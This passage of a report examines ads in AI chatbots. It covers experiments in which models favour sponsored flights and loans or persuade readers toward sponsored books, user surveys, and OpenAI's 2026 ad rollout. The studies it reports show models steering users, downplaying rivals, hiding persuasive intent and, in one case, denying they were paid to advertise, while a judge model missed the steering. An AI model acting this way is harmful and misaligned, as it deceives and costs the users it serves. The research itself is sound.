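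The loan results looked even worse than in the original. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were counted as promoting a payday lender in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models in 958 of 1,000. But Maier and colleagues counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", so a warning to avoid payday loans would also count. They checked 30 replies by hand and put the error below 2%, but 30 replies are too few to support that figure. The true rate is probably high, but less certain than a count of 200 out of 200 would suggest.

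### Asking for a table first

Maier and colleagues also tested what customers could do for themselves. They added one of four short requests to the customer's message and left the website's instructions unchanged.

| Request added by the customer | Sponsored flight, ten open-weight models | Sponsored flight, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
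| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The request for a table worked best, but it also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. That instruction alone worked nearly as well in the open-weight models, so most of the improvement probably came from the clear rule rather than the table. A model that favours sponsors when the customer's wishes are vague seems to have little opportunity to do so once the customer states exactly how to choose.

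Asking for comparisons is harder when price isn't the main concern. Someone looking for a therapist or a first guitar may be asking the chatbot because they don't know what to compare. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that it wouldn't help the borrowers either, since a person who needs money by tonight can't shop around. They still consider teaching people to ask for comparisons the most powerful remedy they measured, at a tiny fraction of the cost of retraining every chatbot.

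### Steering through the questions

A shopping assistant often asks a question before it recommends a product, and a sponsor could influence which question it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tested this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, a much newer model than those in the flight test.

Each of Li's simulated shoppers chose between two products with three scored features and had fixed preferences that the model couldn't see. The model asked the shopper one question about which of two features mattered more. In a separate step, the same model recommended a product using the product details and the shopper's answer, without knowing which product had a sponsor.

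Suppose headphones A cost $103 and score 9, 4 and 6 out of 10 for sound, comfort and battery life, while the sponsored headphones B cost $114 and score 4, 10 and 6. (Li does not name the first feature; sound is an example.) The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. A shopper who cares mostly about sound, then comfort, then battery life truthfully answers "comfort", and the recommender picks B. By Li's formula, which weighs the features by the shopper's preferences and subtracts a little for price, A is worth 0.760 to this shopper and B 0.525. The assistant asked about comfort, B's greatest strength, and battery life, on which the products tie, but not about sound, on which A is better.

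Li compared three instructions across 40 cases. With a neutral instruction, the recommender chose the sponsored product 40% of the time. When the instruction said the platform would benefit from one product but the assistant should remain helpful, no choice changed. When Li told the assistant to ask about the sponsor's strength and avoid asking about its rival's, the rate rose to 70%, which left 12 shoppers worse off and none better off.

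The mild instruction had no effect on GPT-6 Sol, which is encouraging, but this doesn't show that newer models would pass the flight test. The instruction was weaker than "prioritize displaying" and applied only to the choice of question. Li's shoppers were also simulated, and every product category used the same basic pattern of scores.

The 70% result matters for the safeguards developers rely on, because an auditor who checked only the final recommendations would have missed the steering, which happened one step earlier. The model had no information about the sponsor when it made its recommendations, and they followed from what the shopper said, yet the sponsor still gained. A second model judged 20 of these conversations and rated every final answer consistent with the evidence, including five in which the shopper had clearly lost out.

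### Who the agent works for

Wu and colleagues cast the model as an employee of the booking website, which may partly explain why it favoured sponsors. According to Li, Davood Wadi and Yu Ma's *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?* (2026) varied whom a shopping agent represented. Wadi and Ma found, in the words of their subtitle, that role assignment "induces sponsorship bias". The replication supports this, since asking the model to act as the customer's independent adviser more than halved the rate of sponsored recommendations, even though the website's instruction to favour sponsors remained.

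An agent that works for the buyer can still encounter ads on the sites where it shops. *CAVEAT* (2026) describes a simulated marketplace that tests how agents respond to them. The marketplace puts its preferred products near the top of the results, labels them as sponsored, and adds discount badges and low-stock warnings that are accurate but distracting.

A paid position near the top may be worth less when an agent does the shopping. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, found that agents examine more listings than people do and are less deterred by a low position. Position affected the agents' final choices mainly when they used little reasoning. Sellers may therefore gain more by improving the product details that agents compare than by buying a higher position.

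Results like these can date quickly. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that a model update can change which products an agent chooses, even when the products stay the same. Developers have since replaced all four models in the flight-booking table. Two newer open-weight models in the replication also recommended the sponsored flight: Alibaba's Qwen3.6 in 73% of trials and Google's small Gemma 4 in 45%. So the behaviour had not disappeared by the spring of 2026, but neither the replication nor Li's study repeated the flight test on the newest models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

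### Whether live chatbots get such instructions

In all these experiments, researchers wrote the instructions themselves. The results show that many models will comply with a mild commercial request at the user's expense, but not that OpenAI makes such a request of the model in ChatGPT. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that it does, and doing so would break its promise of answer independence.

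The little evidence from live products fits that promise. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) report knowing of only one audit of ads in a working chatbot, which found that ChatGPT shows them below the answer and separate from its text. But an audit of where ads appear can't rule out a hidden preference for sponsors in the answer. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) argues that ChatGPT's advice serves buyers, and that habits such as showing alternatives look like poor salesmanship only to the merchant. It recommends that brands wanting a sales agent run a separate one and disclose its commercial role.

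The flight test more closely matches the situation of the many businesses that build their own assistants on a frontier developer's model. A booking website writes its own system prompt, which OpenAI's promise about ChatGPT does not cover. Wu and colleagues therefore want regulators and users to hold the websites, as well as the companies that make the models, responsible for the websites' chatbots.

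Paid promotion can also reach a model without instruction from its operator. Agents use outside tools to search for products or compare prices, and some return sponsored items or links that earn the tool's owner a commission. In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues surveyed 101,363 publicly accessible tool servers and found evidence of advertising on 579 of them, or 0.57%. The practice is still rare, but only 9.3% of the ads they collected were explicitly labelled as sponsored.

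Even when a paid item is labelled, the label reaches the agent as text, and the user sees it only if the model includes it in its reply. The flight test gives little reason to expect that it will. Pouryousef and colleagues propose that tools mark each paid item in a standard data field, so that the user's own software can display the label whatever the model writes.

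## What users notice, choose and trust

A "Sponsored" label, meant to make people read more carefully, seems to do little when a chatbot argues for the sponsored product, according to a large experiment on book choice by researchers at Princeton University.

### The book experiment

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks. Each chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, priced between $2.99 and $10, and expected to receive it afterwards. The software secretly treated a fifth of the books it displayed as sponsored. It picked these at random, so they were no better or worse on average than the others, and someone unaffected by the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

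There were five groups of about 400 people. One group used an ordinary search page, which put two sponsored books at the top of every ten results. The other four talked to a chatbot that ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro or one of two Chinese models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235B. Each time the chatbot searched the catalogue, it got back five books, one of them sponsored.

For one chatbot group, the sponsored book came first, with its normal description. For another, the researchers told the model to persuade people to choose the sponsored book. A third group got the same persuasion, but they were warned that the chatbot would promote some products, and each of those products had a "Sponsored" label. For the last group, the researchers told the model to persuade people without letting them notice.

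| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after learning of the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chatbot persuades, with label and warning | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
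| Chatbot persuades and hides its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Listing sponsored books first had little effect by itself. People using the search page chose sponsored books at a rate statistically indistinguishable from chance, and the chatbot that only listed those books first did not do significantly better. Telling the model to persuade people raised the share who chose sponsored books by another 34 percentage points. With the neutral chatbot, 73.2% of people chose a book without a sponsor. If persuasion put nobody off the sponsored books, it changed the choice of nearly half of those people.

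The 61.2% figure is therefore a poor guide to the effect of ChatGPT's current ads, which appear below the answer and, according to OpenAI, do not influence it. The neutral chatbot is a closer match, although the sponsored book was still one of its own recommendations. The 61.2% figure is a better guide to what a shop could achieve by giving its own assistant a sales target.

The rate was 5.7 points lower with the label and warning, but the difference was not statistically significant. They may still have had an effect, since the standard errors suggest that the results fit anything from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of about one. The comparison is also slightly weakened because the group without labels took part in January and the labelled group in February. Even a 12-point drop would have left about half of the participants choosing a sponsored book.

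The five models did not differ significantly in how well they persuaded people. This is surprising because some models favoured the sponsor far more often than others in the flight-booking test. One likely reason is that the instruction to persuade was more direct than the instructions in that test. Another is that recommending one decent novel over another does a reader little harm, whereas the sponsored flight cost about twice as much as the alternative.

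### How the models persuaded people

Salvi and colleagues searched the transcripts for eleven persuasive tactics. When the model was free to persuade openly, it praised sponsored books with superlatives or emotional language 96 percentage points more often than other books, and tied them to the reader's tastes 65 points more often. Outright false claims were rare, and only 3 points more common for sponsored books, although about a fifth of people in the small survey by Xu and colleagues had worried that ads written by a model would contain misinformation.

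The models also described books without a sponsor less favorably. They added caveats or warnings to these books 55 percentage points more often and gave them flat, brief descriptions 42 points more often. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. Without saying anything false, a model could spend a paragraph on how well the sponsored mystery suits a reader who likes slow plots, then call its rival a solid thriller that some people find confusing.

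These two ways of playing down the alternatives were the strongest predictors of a sponsored choice, ahead of personalisation. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for persuasion as a whole, because the models chose their own tactics, and readers who were easy to sway may have led the models to use more of them.

When the model had to hide its intent, it treated the books more evenly. The gap in flat descriptions shrank from 42 points to 8, and the gap in personalisation halved. This made the promotion harder to spot but less effective. Compared with the neutral chatbot, open persuasion gained the sponsors 34 points and hidden persuasion only 14, so hiding it removed about 60% of the benefit. A company that feared exposure could still prefer hidden persuasion.

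### Noticing the promotion, and keeping the book

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which products the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the products they named that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

Most people scored zero because they suspected nothing, but those who suspected bias could often identify the promoted book. Only 22.3% of the group that faced open persuasion reported any bias, and the books they named were sponsored about 80% of the time. When the model concealed the persuasion, 14.6% reported bias, and they were right 68% of the time.

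The labelled group's score of 35.1% is odd, since the labels were on the screen. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the label but didn't apply it to the chatbot's advice. Some people may also not have considered an openly labelled promotion to be bias, in which case the score understates what they saw.

Participants could then keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% of each group kept it, and no two groups differed significantly. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot had really convinced people, because those it had only pressured would presumably have taken the money.

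That reading is plausible, but the test gives it only limited support. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet roughly two-thirds of people preferred a dollar, so most did not value their choice highly whether or not a chatbot had steered them. The sponsored books also closely matched what people had asked for. The result suggests that people can be content with a choice somebody else has steered, but it can't show that they would lose nothing by it, since someone can be pleased with a flight and still have overpaid for it.

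The people who used a chatbot enjoyed the experience more than those who used the search page, but they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it.

Finally, the researchers told participants which books had been sponsored and why, and let them choose again between the book and the dollar. In the persuasion groups, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 points from only about a third, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept it changed their minds. The share fell just as much in the labelled group, although participants there had known from the start that the chatbot would promote some books. They evidently learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the label. The researchers also described the experiment as a study of manipulation, which may have encouraged people to feel manipulated.

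The experiment covered only a single session with a cheap product, so its results may not hold in other settings. Over months, people might come to trust a shopping chatbot more, or grow suspicious of it. The effect could also be stronger if advertisers paid to reach the readers most likely to want their books.

### Ads in cover letters and meal plans

Much of what people ask a chatbot has nothing to do with shopping. In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), published in final form as *Ads That Talk Back* (2025), Tang, Sun and colleagues studied ads placed inside a chatbot's answers during everyday tasks. They built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT and told 179 participants that the study was about its personality. Participants planned meals, wrote stories or cover letters, and then used the chatbot as they liked for a few minutes.

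The software guessed each person's interests, background and personality from their messages. It then had the model, either GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5, work a suitable product into its answers. Some participants saw no ads, some saw unlabeled ads, and some saw ads with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of each answer that contained one.

In the groups with ads, between 67% and 88% of people noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant saw Coursera and LinkedIn in an answer and assumed the chatbot had named them because they were popular and trustworthy. Only about half of the people who were shown the "Sponsored" link noticed it. Hardly any clicked on it, though Tang and colleagues give inconsistent figures of two, three and four.

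With GPT-4o, people rated the chatbot with unlabelled ads as more credible and more helpful than the same chatbot without ads. Some mistook the advertisers' links for references. Interviews in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) help explain why. The people interviewed were wary of paid links because they had seen so many on search engines and social media, but they trusted citations, which reminded them of academic work. Their experience with Google's ads would not have protected them from an ad that looked like a source.

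The label lowered GPT-4o's ratings, but people still found the labelled version more credible and helpful than the chatbot without ads. GPT-3.5 advertised more clumsily, and people liked the products less when it promoted them. One participant called it "more of a salesperson". Each combination of model and ad type had only about 30 participants, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The contrast between the models is still a concern because today's chatbots write far better than GPT-4o did.

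Participants became much more negative when the survey began asking about advertising. The drawbacks they listed included worse answers (53 people), biased recommendations (39) and manipulation (26). One participant wrote "It LIED to me" about the chatbot, which had said no when the participant asked whether somebody was paying it to advertise.

Another participant was applying for a teaching job, and the chatbot added a passage to the cover letter about making classroom materials with Canva, a design service. The ad changed what the applicant was telling the employer about themselves. An ad label on the chatbot's answer would not have helped the employer, who would see only the letter.

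About 18 people complained about the ads or asked about them in the chat, far more than clicked on the label. One typed "remove the portion about nike, please". GPT-4o usually put such requests ahead of its advertising instructions, while GPT-3.5 struggled with them. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend building ad controls into the chatbot's replies instead of relying on the usual labels and links.

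The test chatbot advertised wherever a product was even remotely relevant, nearly eight times per conversation on average. A real service would probably show fewer ads, which would annoy people less but might make each one harder to recognise.

### Where people would rather see the ad

A label doesn't do much on its own, so its effect may depend on where the ad appears. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) took 258 conversations and put the same short ad before the answer, early in it, late in it and after it, both with and without a "Sponsored" label.

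Twelve students and researchers compared the versions two at a time. They judged, among other things, which one read more smoothly, which ad stood out more and which version they preferred overall. A statistical model turned their 18,576 judgments into a score for each of the four positions. The scores add up to 1, so each position would score 0.25 if people had no preference.

| Position of the ad | Overall preference, no label | Overall preference, labelled |
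|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.132 | 0.176 |
| Early in the answer | 0.235 | 0.208 |
| Late in the answer | 0.352 | 0.252 |
| After the answer | 0.281 | 0.364 |

People liked unlabelled ads best when they were blended into the later part of the answer, and labelled ads best when they came after it. These preferences are fairly mild. Ignoring ties, the chance that one position beats another is its score divided by the sum of the two scores. For labelled ads, placement after the answer would beat placement in the later part about 59% of the time (0.364 ÷ (0.364 + 0.252)).

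The raters also said which ad they would click on if they had to choose one. When ads were unlabelled, the position raters liked best had a click score of only 0.199, compared with 0.325 for an ad after the answer. When ads were labelled, the position after the answer scored highest on both overall preference and clicks. This suggests that developers who label their ads have little to gain by moving them into the text. OpenAI's layout, a labelled box below the answer, is close to the version that did best.

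However, twelve raters from universities are a narrow group. Every version they saw contained an ad, so they could say where they preferred it but had no way to choose a version without one. Choosing an ad because the survey requires it is also very different from clicking on one.

Ai and colleagues tried replacing the raters with eight leading AI models, which would be a cheap way for a developer to test its designs, but the models did badly. When the researchers swapped the order of the two versions, even the most consistent model gave conflicting judgments in about a quarter of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 gave labelled ads after the answer a score of 0.846, while people gave them 0.364. A developer that relied on such a model would greatly overestimate how much its users cared about where ads appeared.

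### Disliking ads, distrusting answers and leaving

Surveys from early 2026 asked whether people dislike ads, whether they trust a chatbot's answers and whether they keep using it. The results look contradictory unless one treats these as separate questions. Someone can dislike ads and still trust the answers above them, or stop trusting the answers and keep using the chatbot because it is free and still useful.

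Many users disliked ads in chatbots. In a January survey of American chatbot users by Mod7 Research Strategy, 46% were resistant both to ads and to letting an AI agent shop for them, according to EMARKETER's *Most genAI users reject AI ads and shopping agents alike*. A pollster writing in Fortune (2026) reported that 26% of consumers found AI ads helpful, while nearly half thought ads would undermine a chatbot's credibility.

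In an Ipsos survey of 1,085 American adults in late January, an even larger share, 63%, said ads in AI search results would make them trust the results less, according to EMARKETER's *Most consumers say ads would undermine the trust they're placing in AI*. OpenAI's ads began less than two weeks later, so most respondents had only imagined the ads they were asked about. Some may have pictured paid answers, which would deserve less trust, and others may have pictured a box at the bottom of the page.

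Far fewer people expected to leave. The market research company Zappi reported in *Consumers open to AI ads, but trust and personalization risks remain* that 60% of people who used free AI assistants said they would keep using a version with ads, 17% would pay to avoid the ads, and 17% would switch to an assistant without them. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* reached a similar conclusion from a poll of 409 people in the United States, Britain and Canada. The vast majority would accept some ads in return for free use, depending on how easy the ads were to ignore, what happened to their data and whether they believed the answers were unbiased. Forrester did not weight its sample to represent those countries.

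If the Zappi figure proved accurate, a free service would lose about one user in six to rivals, which would be serious. But the figure could be too high, because people who say they will switch may not, or too low, because people who expect to stay may gradually leave, as many of Pandora's listeners did.

No independent survey seems to have measured the same people's trust in ChatGPT before and after its ads arrived. Surveys that sample current users each time could mislead, because average trust rises when the least trusting people leave, even if nobody who stays trusts the chatbot more. If 600 of 1,000 users trust a chatbot and ads drive away 100 of those who don't, the share who trust it rises from 60% to 67%. In a YouGov survey of British users of generative AI, those who used it least were also less trusting. Only 24% of those who used it less than once a week trusted its output somewhat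 or completely, compared with 59% of those who used it more than six times a week.

### What OpenAI has reported

OpenAI is the only organisation that could easily measure all this, and it has published very little. On 26 March 2026, a little over six weeks after the launch, it reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and "low dismissal rates of ads" in an update to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), and gave these results as a reason for expanding beyond the United States. On 31 August, it wrote that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience "have remained strong" throughout the global rollout.

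OpenAI gave no figures with either statement. It has not explained what its trust metrics are, and they could be anything from survey answers to how often people come back. It also has not said how many people it measured, in which countries, or whether it compared people who saw ads with similar people who did not. A claim of "no impact" needs a comparison, and OpenAI could have made a good one by withholding ads from a random group of free users. The August wording is weaker, because a score that fell from 80 to 75 might still be strong.

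In Pandora's experiment, the full effect of heavier advertising on listening took more than a year to appear, so six weeks was probably too short to detect a slow loss of trust or use.

A low dismissal rate does not necessarily mean that few users object to the ads. Suppose 1,000 people each see 50 ads, and 200 of them dismiss two each. That is 400 of 50,000 ads, or 0.8%, but a fifth of the users have dismissed an ad. OpenAI has not said whether its rate is a share of ads or of users. People may also leave an ad alone because they like it, have learned to ignore it or never noticed it. In the study by Tang and colleagues, people who disliked the ads mostly complained to the chatbot, which a count of clicks on the ad's controls would have missed.

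Usage figures at least rule out a mass departure from ChatGPT after the ads began. It still had more than 1.2 billion weekly users eight months later, according to OpenAI. In June, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reported that people were using it more often and for a wider range of tasks. But these figures combine people who see ads with subscribers who don't, and ChatGPT was improving and spreading to new users throughout, so they don't show whether it would have had, say, 100 million more users without ads.

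Averages could also hide how ads affect the people who see the most of them. In August, four researchers published the first detailed audit of advertising in ChatGPT, using 91 simulated accounts. Accounts representing people on lower incomes were more likely to see ads, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. The audit measured only exposure, because simulated accounts can't lose trust or cancel. If poorer users also see more ads in practice, average trust and retention could hold steady even if both fell among those users, who are also the least able to pay for a version without ads.

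Even a full set of good results would need careful interpretation. In the book experiment, people steered by the chatbot were about as willing to keep their books as everyone else, and in the study by Tang and colleagues, unlabelled ads made GPT-4o seem more credible. Trust in ChatGPT should stay steady if its answers are independent of its advertisers, but it might also stay steady if they are not and few people have noticed.

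## OpenAI's launch and how far its promises have held

On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT and published its advertising principles. By October, every promise it had called permanent still held, at least on paper. But it had changed how it ranked ads, where it showed them, whom advertisers could target and what data it exchanged with other companies.

### Why OpenAI went ahead

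OpenAI was spending far more than it earned, and most ChatGPT users paid nothing. Press reports in September 2025 put its expected cash shortfall through 2029 at about $115 billion. That November, Altman said the company had committed about $1.4 trillion to computing over eight years.

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, defended the timing at Davos on 22 January by pointing to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, according to PPC Land (2026). OpenAI was also preparing for a possible public share sale, and 凤凰网, relaying Reuters, describes the push into advertising as a way to raise revenue beforehand. In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI expected to earn $1 billion from free users in 2026. By spring, its internal target for ads alone was $2.4 billion.

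In OpenAI's public explanation, *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), Fidji Simo wrote that ads would let more people use the company's tools "with fewer usage limits or without having to pay". She described its subscription and business divisions as already strong, with ads as one of several sources of income. This is compatible with the forecast losses, since a business can grow quickly and still spend more than it earns.

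It is harder to tell whether ads have widened access. Free users who switch ads off get a smaller allowance than those who keep them on, but OpenAI sets both limits and could have created that gap by cutting the ad-free allowance rather than raising the one with ads. A fairer test would compare what free users had before February 2026 with what they get now with ads on.

The argument is also weaker for ChatGPT Go, whose subscribers pay and still see ads. Go had launched in 171 countries since August 2025, and Simo's announcement brought it to the United States. Ads may keep Go's price down, but OpenAI also has a commercial reason to show them to people who have already shown they will spend money.

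### The launch, the Super Bowl and a resignation

Simo set out five principles:

- Mission alignment: OpenAI pursues advertising only in support of its mission and to make AI more accessible.
- Answer independence: ads do not influence answers, and OpenAI keeps them separate and clearly labelled.
- Conversation privacy: OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells them users' data.
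- Choice and control: users can turn off personalisation and clear the data used for ads, and will always have some way to avoid ads altogether.
- Long-term value: OpenAI does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and puts trust and user experience above revenue.

The test began on 9 February with logged-in American adults on the Free and Go plans. Early advertisers included Target, Ford and Adobe. They paid $60 per thousand views and had to commit at least $200,000, according to PPC Land.

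In January, OpenAI said it would choose test ads using the current conversation. When it announced the launch 24 days later, it said it would also use past chats and past interactions with ads, a change from contextual to personalised targeting. OpenAI had already mentioned personalisation, which users could turn off, in its principles, but someone who had read only its description of the test would have expected ads based on the current conversation alone.

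Wigington Intelligence's *OpenAI's February 2026 Privacy Policy* notes that Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials ran the day before the launch. In them, actors played chatbots that interrupted their advice to promote a product. In one, a man asks how to talk to his mother, and the chatbot ends up telling him about a dating site.

Altman replied on X that the commercials were funny but dishonest, and that OpenAI would never run ads that way. He added that more people in Texas used ChatGPT for free than used Claude in the whole United States. He had a point about dishonesty. The commercials showed promotion inside the answer, which OpenAI had ruled out three weeks earlier, and a viewer could easily have taken them as a preview of ChatGPT's ads. They were harder to rebut as a prediction of where advertising income eventually leads a company. The size of ChatGPT's free audience doesn't counter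 that prediction, because a larger audience also increases the temptation to put promotion inside answers.

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI, resigned as the test began and explained why in the New York Times on 11 February. She accepted that AI was expensive to run and did not think advertising was wrong in itself. But she was concerned that people had told ChatGPT about their health, relationships and beliefs partly because they thought it had nothing to sell them. She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles, but argued that later ones might not, because the company was building a business that would give it strong reasons to override its own rules.

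Hitzig compared OpenAI to Facebook, which had promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes, then abandoned or weakened those commitments as advertising grew. She suggested other ways to fund free access or restrain the company providing it, including subsidies from business customers, independent oversight with binding powers, and trusts or cooperatives that would control users' data.

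This makes her disagreement with OpenAI narrower than Anthropic's. A small labelled ad below a recipe would not have troubled her much if somebody outside the company could stop it from becoming something else. Good behaviour in the first months can't refute her, since she predicted it. The direction in which the rules changed once the money started to arrive matters more.

### Growth, and what advertisers got for their money

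The ads passed $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks of the launch, with more than 600 advertisers, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Advertising to More Markets After US Pilot*. This probably reflects the terms of sale more than the ads' results, since 600 advertisers committing $200,000 each would come to $120 million before anyone knew whether the ads worked.

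OpenAI then hired David Dugan, an advertising executive from Meta, to run its ad business. It also made ads easier to buy by cutting the minimum commitment to $50,000. In May, it opened its self-service Ads Manager to American advertisers of all sizes, except those in restricted categories, according to Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’*.

Expansion abroad was slow at first. By mid-August, OpenAI had extended ads to eight countries outside the United States. It then announced 31 European markets at once, its largest expansion to that point (*ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe*, 2026). The total passed 60 on 23 September, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to Southeast Asia and Taiwan*, and reached 89 on 21 October. The Information reported an October total of 83, but its own figures of 63 countries in September and 26 new ones add up to 89.

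Ad revenue reached an annualised run rate of $1 billion by 31 August, less than 200 days after the launch. In early December, Friar said the rate had risen from $2 billion before the holidays to $3 billion after Cyber Monday on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The $3 billion rate is about $2.50 a year for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users.

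A run rate taken just after one of the busiest shopping days of the year makes the business look bigger than it is. A generous estimate based on Friar's figures puts OpenAI's 2026 ad revenue at about $1.3 billion. It uses an annualized rate of $1 billion from launch to the end of August, although the rate was a tenth of that in March, then $2 billion for September to November and $3 billion for all of December. Unless the $2.4 billion target was itself a run rate, OpenAI will probably miss it by a wide margin, even though the business has grown about thirtyfold since March.

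The Information counted 20,000 advertisers in late August. In October, OpenAI reported that more than 100,000 "have run campaigns", which includes those who tried once and stopped. A run rate of $1 billion across 20,000 advertisers is $50,000 each, while $2 billion across 100,000 is $20,000 each. The average could have fallen because small businesses joined, because disappointed advertisers spent a little and left, or both.

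Some advertisers were disappointed. In late August, several days before OpenAI announced its first billion, agencies were saying on LinkedIn that they saw no results from ChatGPT ads, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). Part of the trouble may have been measurement. In the first months OpenAI could report only views and clicks, so an advertiser couldn't tell a bad campaign from a good one whose sales hadn't been traced.

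OpenAI offered two success stories. Over 28 days, an online shop made $3 in sales for every $1 it spent on ads, and a technology partner found that more than 80% of the visitors its ads brought from ChatGPT were new customers. The shop could still have lost money on the ads. If it kept 30 cents of gross profit from each dollar of sales, it would have made only 90 cents for every dollar it spent on them. The second result is more useful, since new customers are less likely than old ones to have bought anyway, but OpenAI chose both examples, so they may not be typical.

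The number of conversations that suit advertisers is also limited. OpenAI's Colin Fleming said in August that 20% of ChatGPT's weekly users show "commercial intent", according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI says ChatGPT ad revenues have grown 25% in weeks*. The other 800 million or so show little sign of wanting to buy anything. To earn much more from ads, OpenAI has to show them in more countries, sell advertisers better access to the users who are shopping, or find something to sell to the rest. Between April and October, it added targeting options, data from advertisers and a more prominent ad format. Any new ad platform would want these, so they don't show that complaints forced OpenAI to add them, but they fit the kind of pressure Hitzig had described.

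### The promises and the practice

The table compares what OpenAI promised in its January and February announcements with what it was doing in October, mainly according to its user help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*.

| Subject | January and February 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Ads clearly labelled and separate from the answer | Same |
| Answers | Ads do not influence them | Same |
| Minors | No ads on accounts that OpenAI knows or predicts belong to under-18s | Same |
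| Sensitive conversations | No ads near health, mental health or politics | No ads near personal health, mental health or politics |
| Plans without ads | Plus and all higher plans | Same |
| Which ad comes first | The most relevant | Depends on relevance and advertisers' bids |
| Place | Below the answer | Also on screen while ChatGPT generates an image |
| Audience | Logged-in adults | Logged-out users as well |
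| Health and finance companies | No specific rule; OpenAI would be "deliberate" about whom it admitted | Some may advertise if they meet strict criteria |
| Targeting | Guardrails against "narrow ads targeting" | Targeting by location; custom audiences |
| Users' data | Never sold to advertisers, who receive only totals | Same, but OpenAI shares identifiers with marketing partners to promote its own products |

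OpenAI has kept the rules most likely to protect people from serious harm. In January and February, it applied two of them, the bans on ads for minors and near sensitive topics, "during our test". It could have dropped both when it expanded, but it made them part of its general rules.

OpenAI's clearest reversal is in how it ranks ads. In February, it wrote that if several advertisers were eligible, it would first show the one "most relevant to your chat". That was probably true at the time, because OpenAI was selling views at a set price and had no bids to weigh. By October, advertisers could bid for clicks, and OpenAI considered those bids as well as relevance. Users can therefore no longer assume that the ad they see is the best match OpenAI had, though the change doesn't affect answer independence, which concerns the text above the ad.

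Custom audiences are the change that is hardest to reconcile with OpenAI's earlier promise about narrow targeting. The term usually means a list of people, such as past customers, that an advertiser uploads and the platform matches to its accounts. OpenAI announced the feature in August without explaining how its version works. Such a list could be fairly broad, with 100,000 past customers, or as narrow as the 50 people who abandoned a particular purchase last night. Whether OpenAI kept its promise therefore depends on how small a list it accepts.

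Ads during image generation matter less, but they moved quickly from a test to a product. OpenAI announced the format in October and offered it as an open beta in Ads Manager from the 26th, according to its *Creating ads for ChatGPT Ads*.

OpenAI's permanent promises leave it free to change much about its ads. In February it listed what would "always remain true": independent answers, private conversations and meaningful control for users. The list doesn't cover the position of ads, their number, the rules for advertisers or the exemption for Plus. OpenAI says Plus will not have ads, but its permanent commitment is only to offer some way of avoiding them, "including a paid tier that's ad-free". It could put ads in the $20 Plus plan and still keep that commitment, as long as the $200 plan stayed ad-free. Nothing suggests that it intends to, though Go is already a paid plan with ads.

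Ads that hold a conversation may be the hardest test of labels and separation. Simo had said in January that users might soon be able to question an ad before buying, and OpenAI began testing sponsored agents in September. In April, The Next Web (2026) reported that the advertising company Smartly was helping to build a conversational format, and warned that it could blur the line between commercial and ordinary content more effectively than anything from Google or Meta. In August, OpenAI wrote that it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users. In advertising, native usually describes an ad that resembles the material around it. Such ads can still be labeled, but the visual separation OpenAI promised becomes harder to maintain as they look and behave more like ChatGPT.

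### What OpenAI shares, and with whom

The data rules caused more confusion than any other change because information moves both to and from OpenAI, for different purposes. OpenAI revised its American privacy policy on 9 February, the day ads began, and again on 30 April. In the April version, OpenAI stated for the first time that it may receive information from advertisers, including about users' purchases, and that it shares limited information with outside marketing partners.

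The outgoing data has nothing to do with selling space in ChatGPT. OpenAI buys ads for itself on other companies' sites and apps, and it wants them to reach the right people. Its help page *How We Promote OpenAI on Third-Party Properties* names the recipients only as partners "like social networks and large advertising platforms". OpenAI sends them identifiers, which can include:

- a cookie ID linked to the user's browser or device,
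- the user's IP address, and
- a hashed version of the user's email address or phone number.

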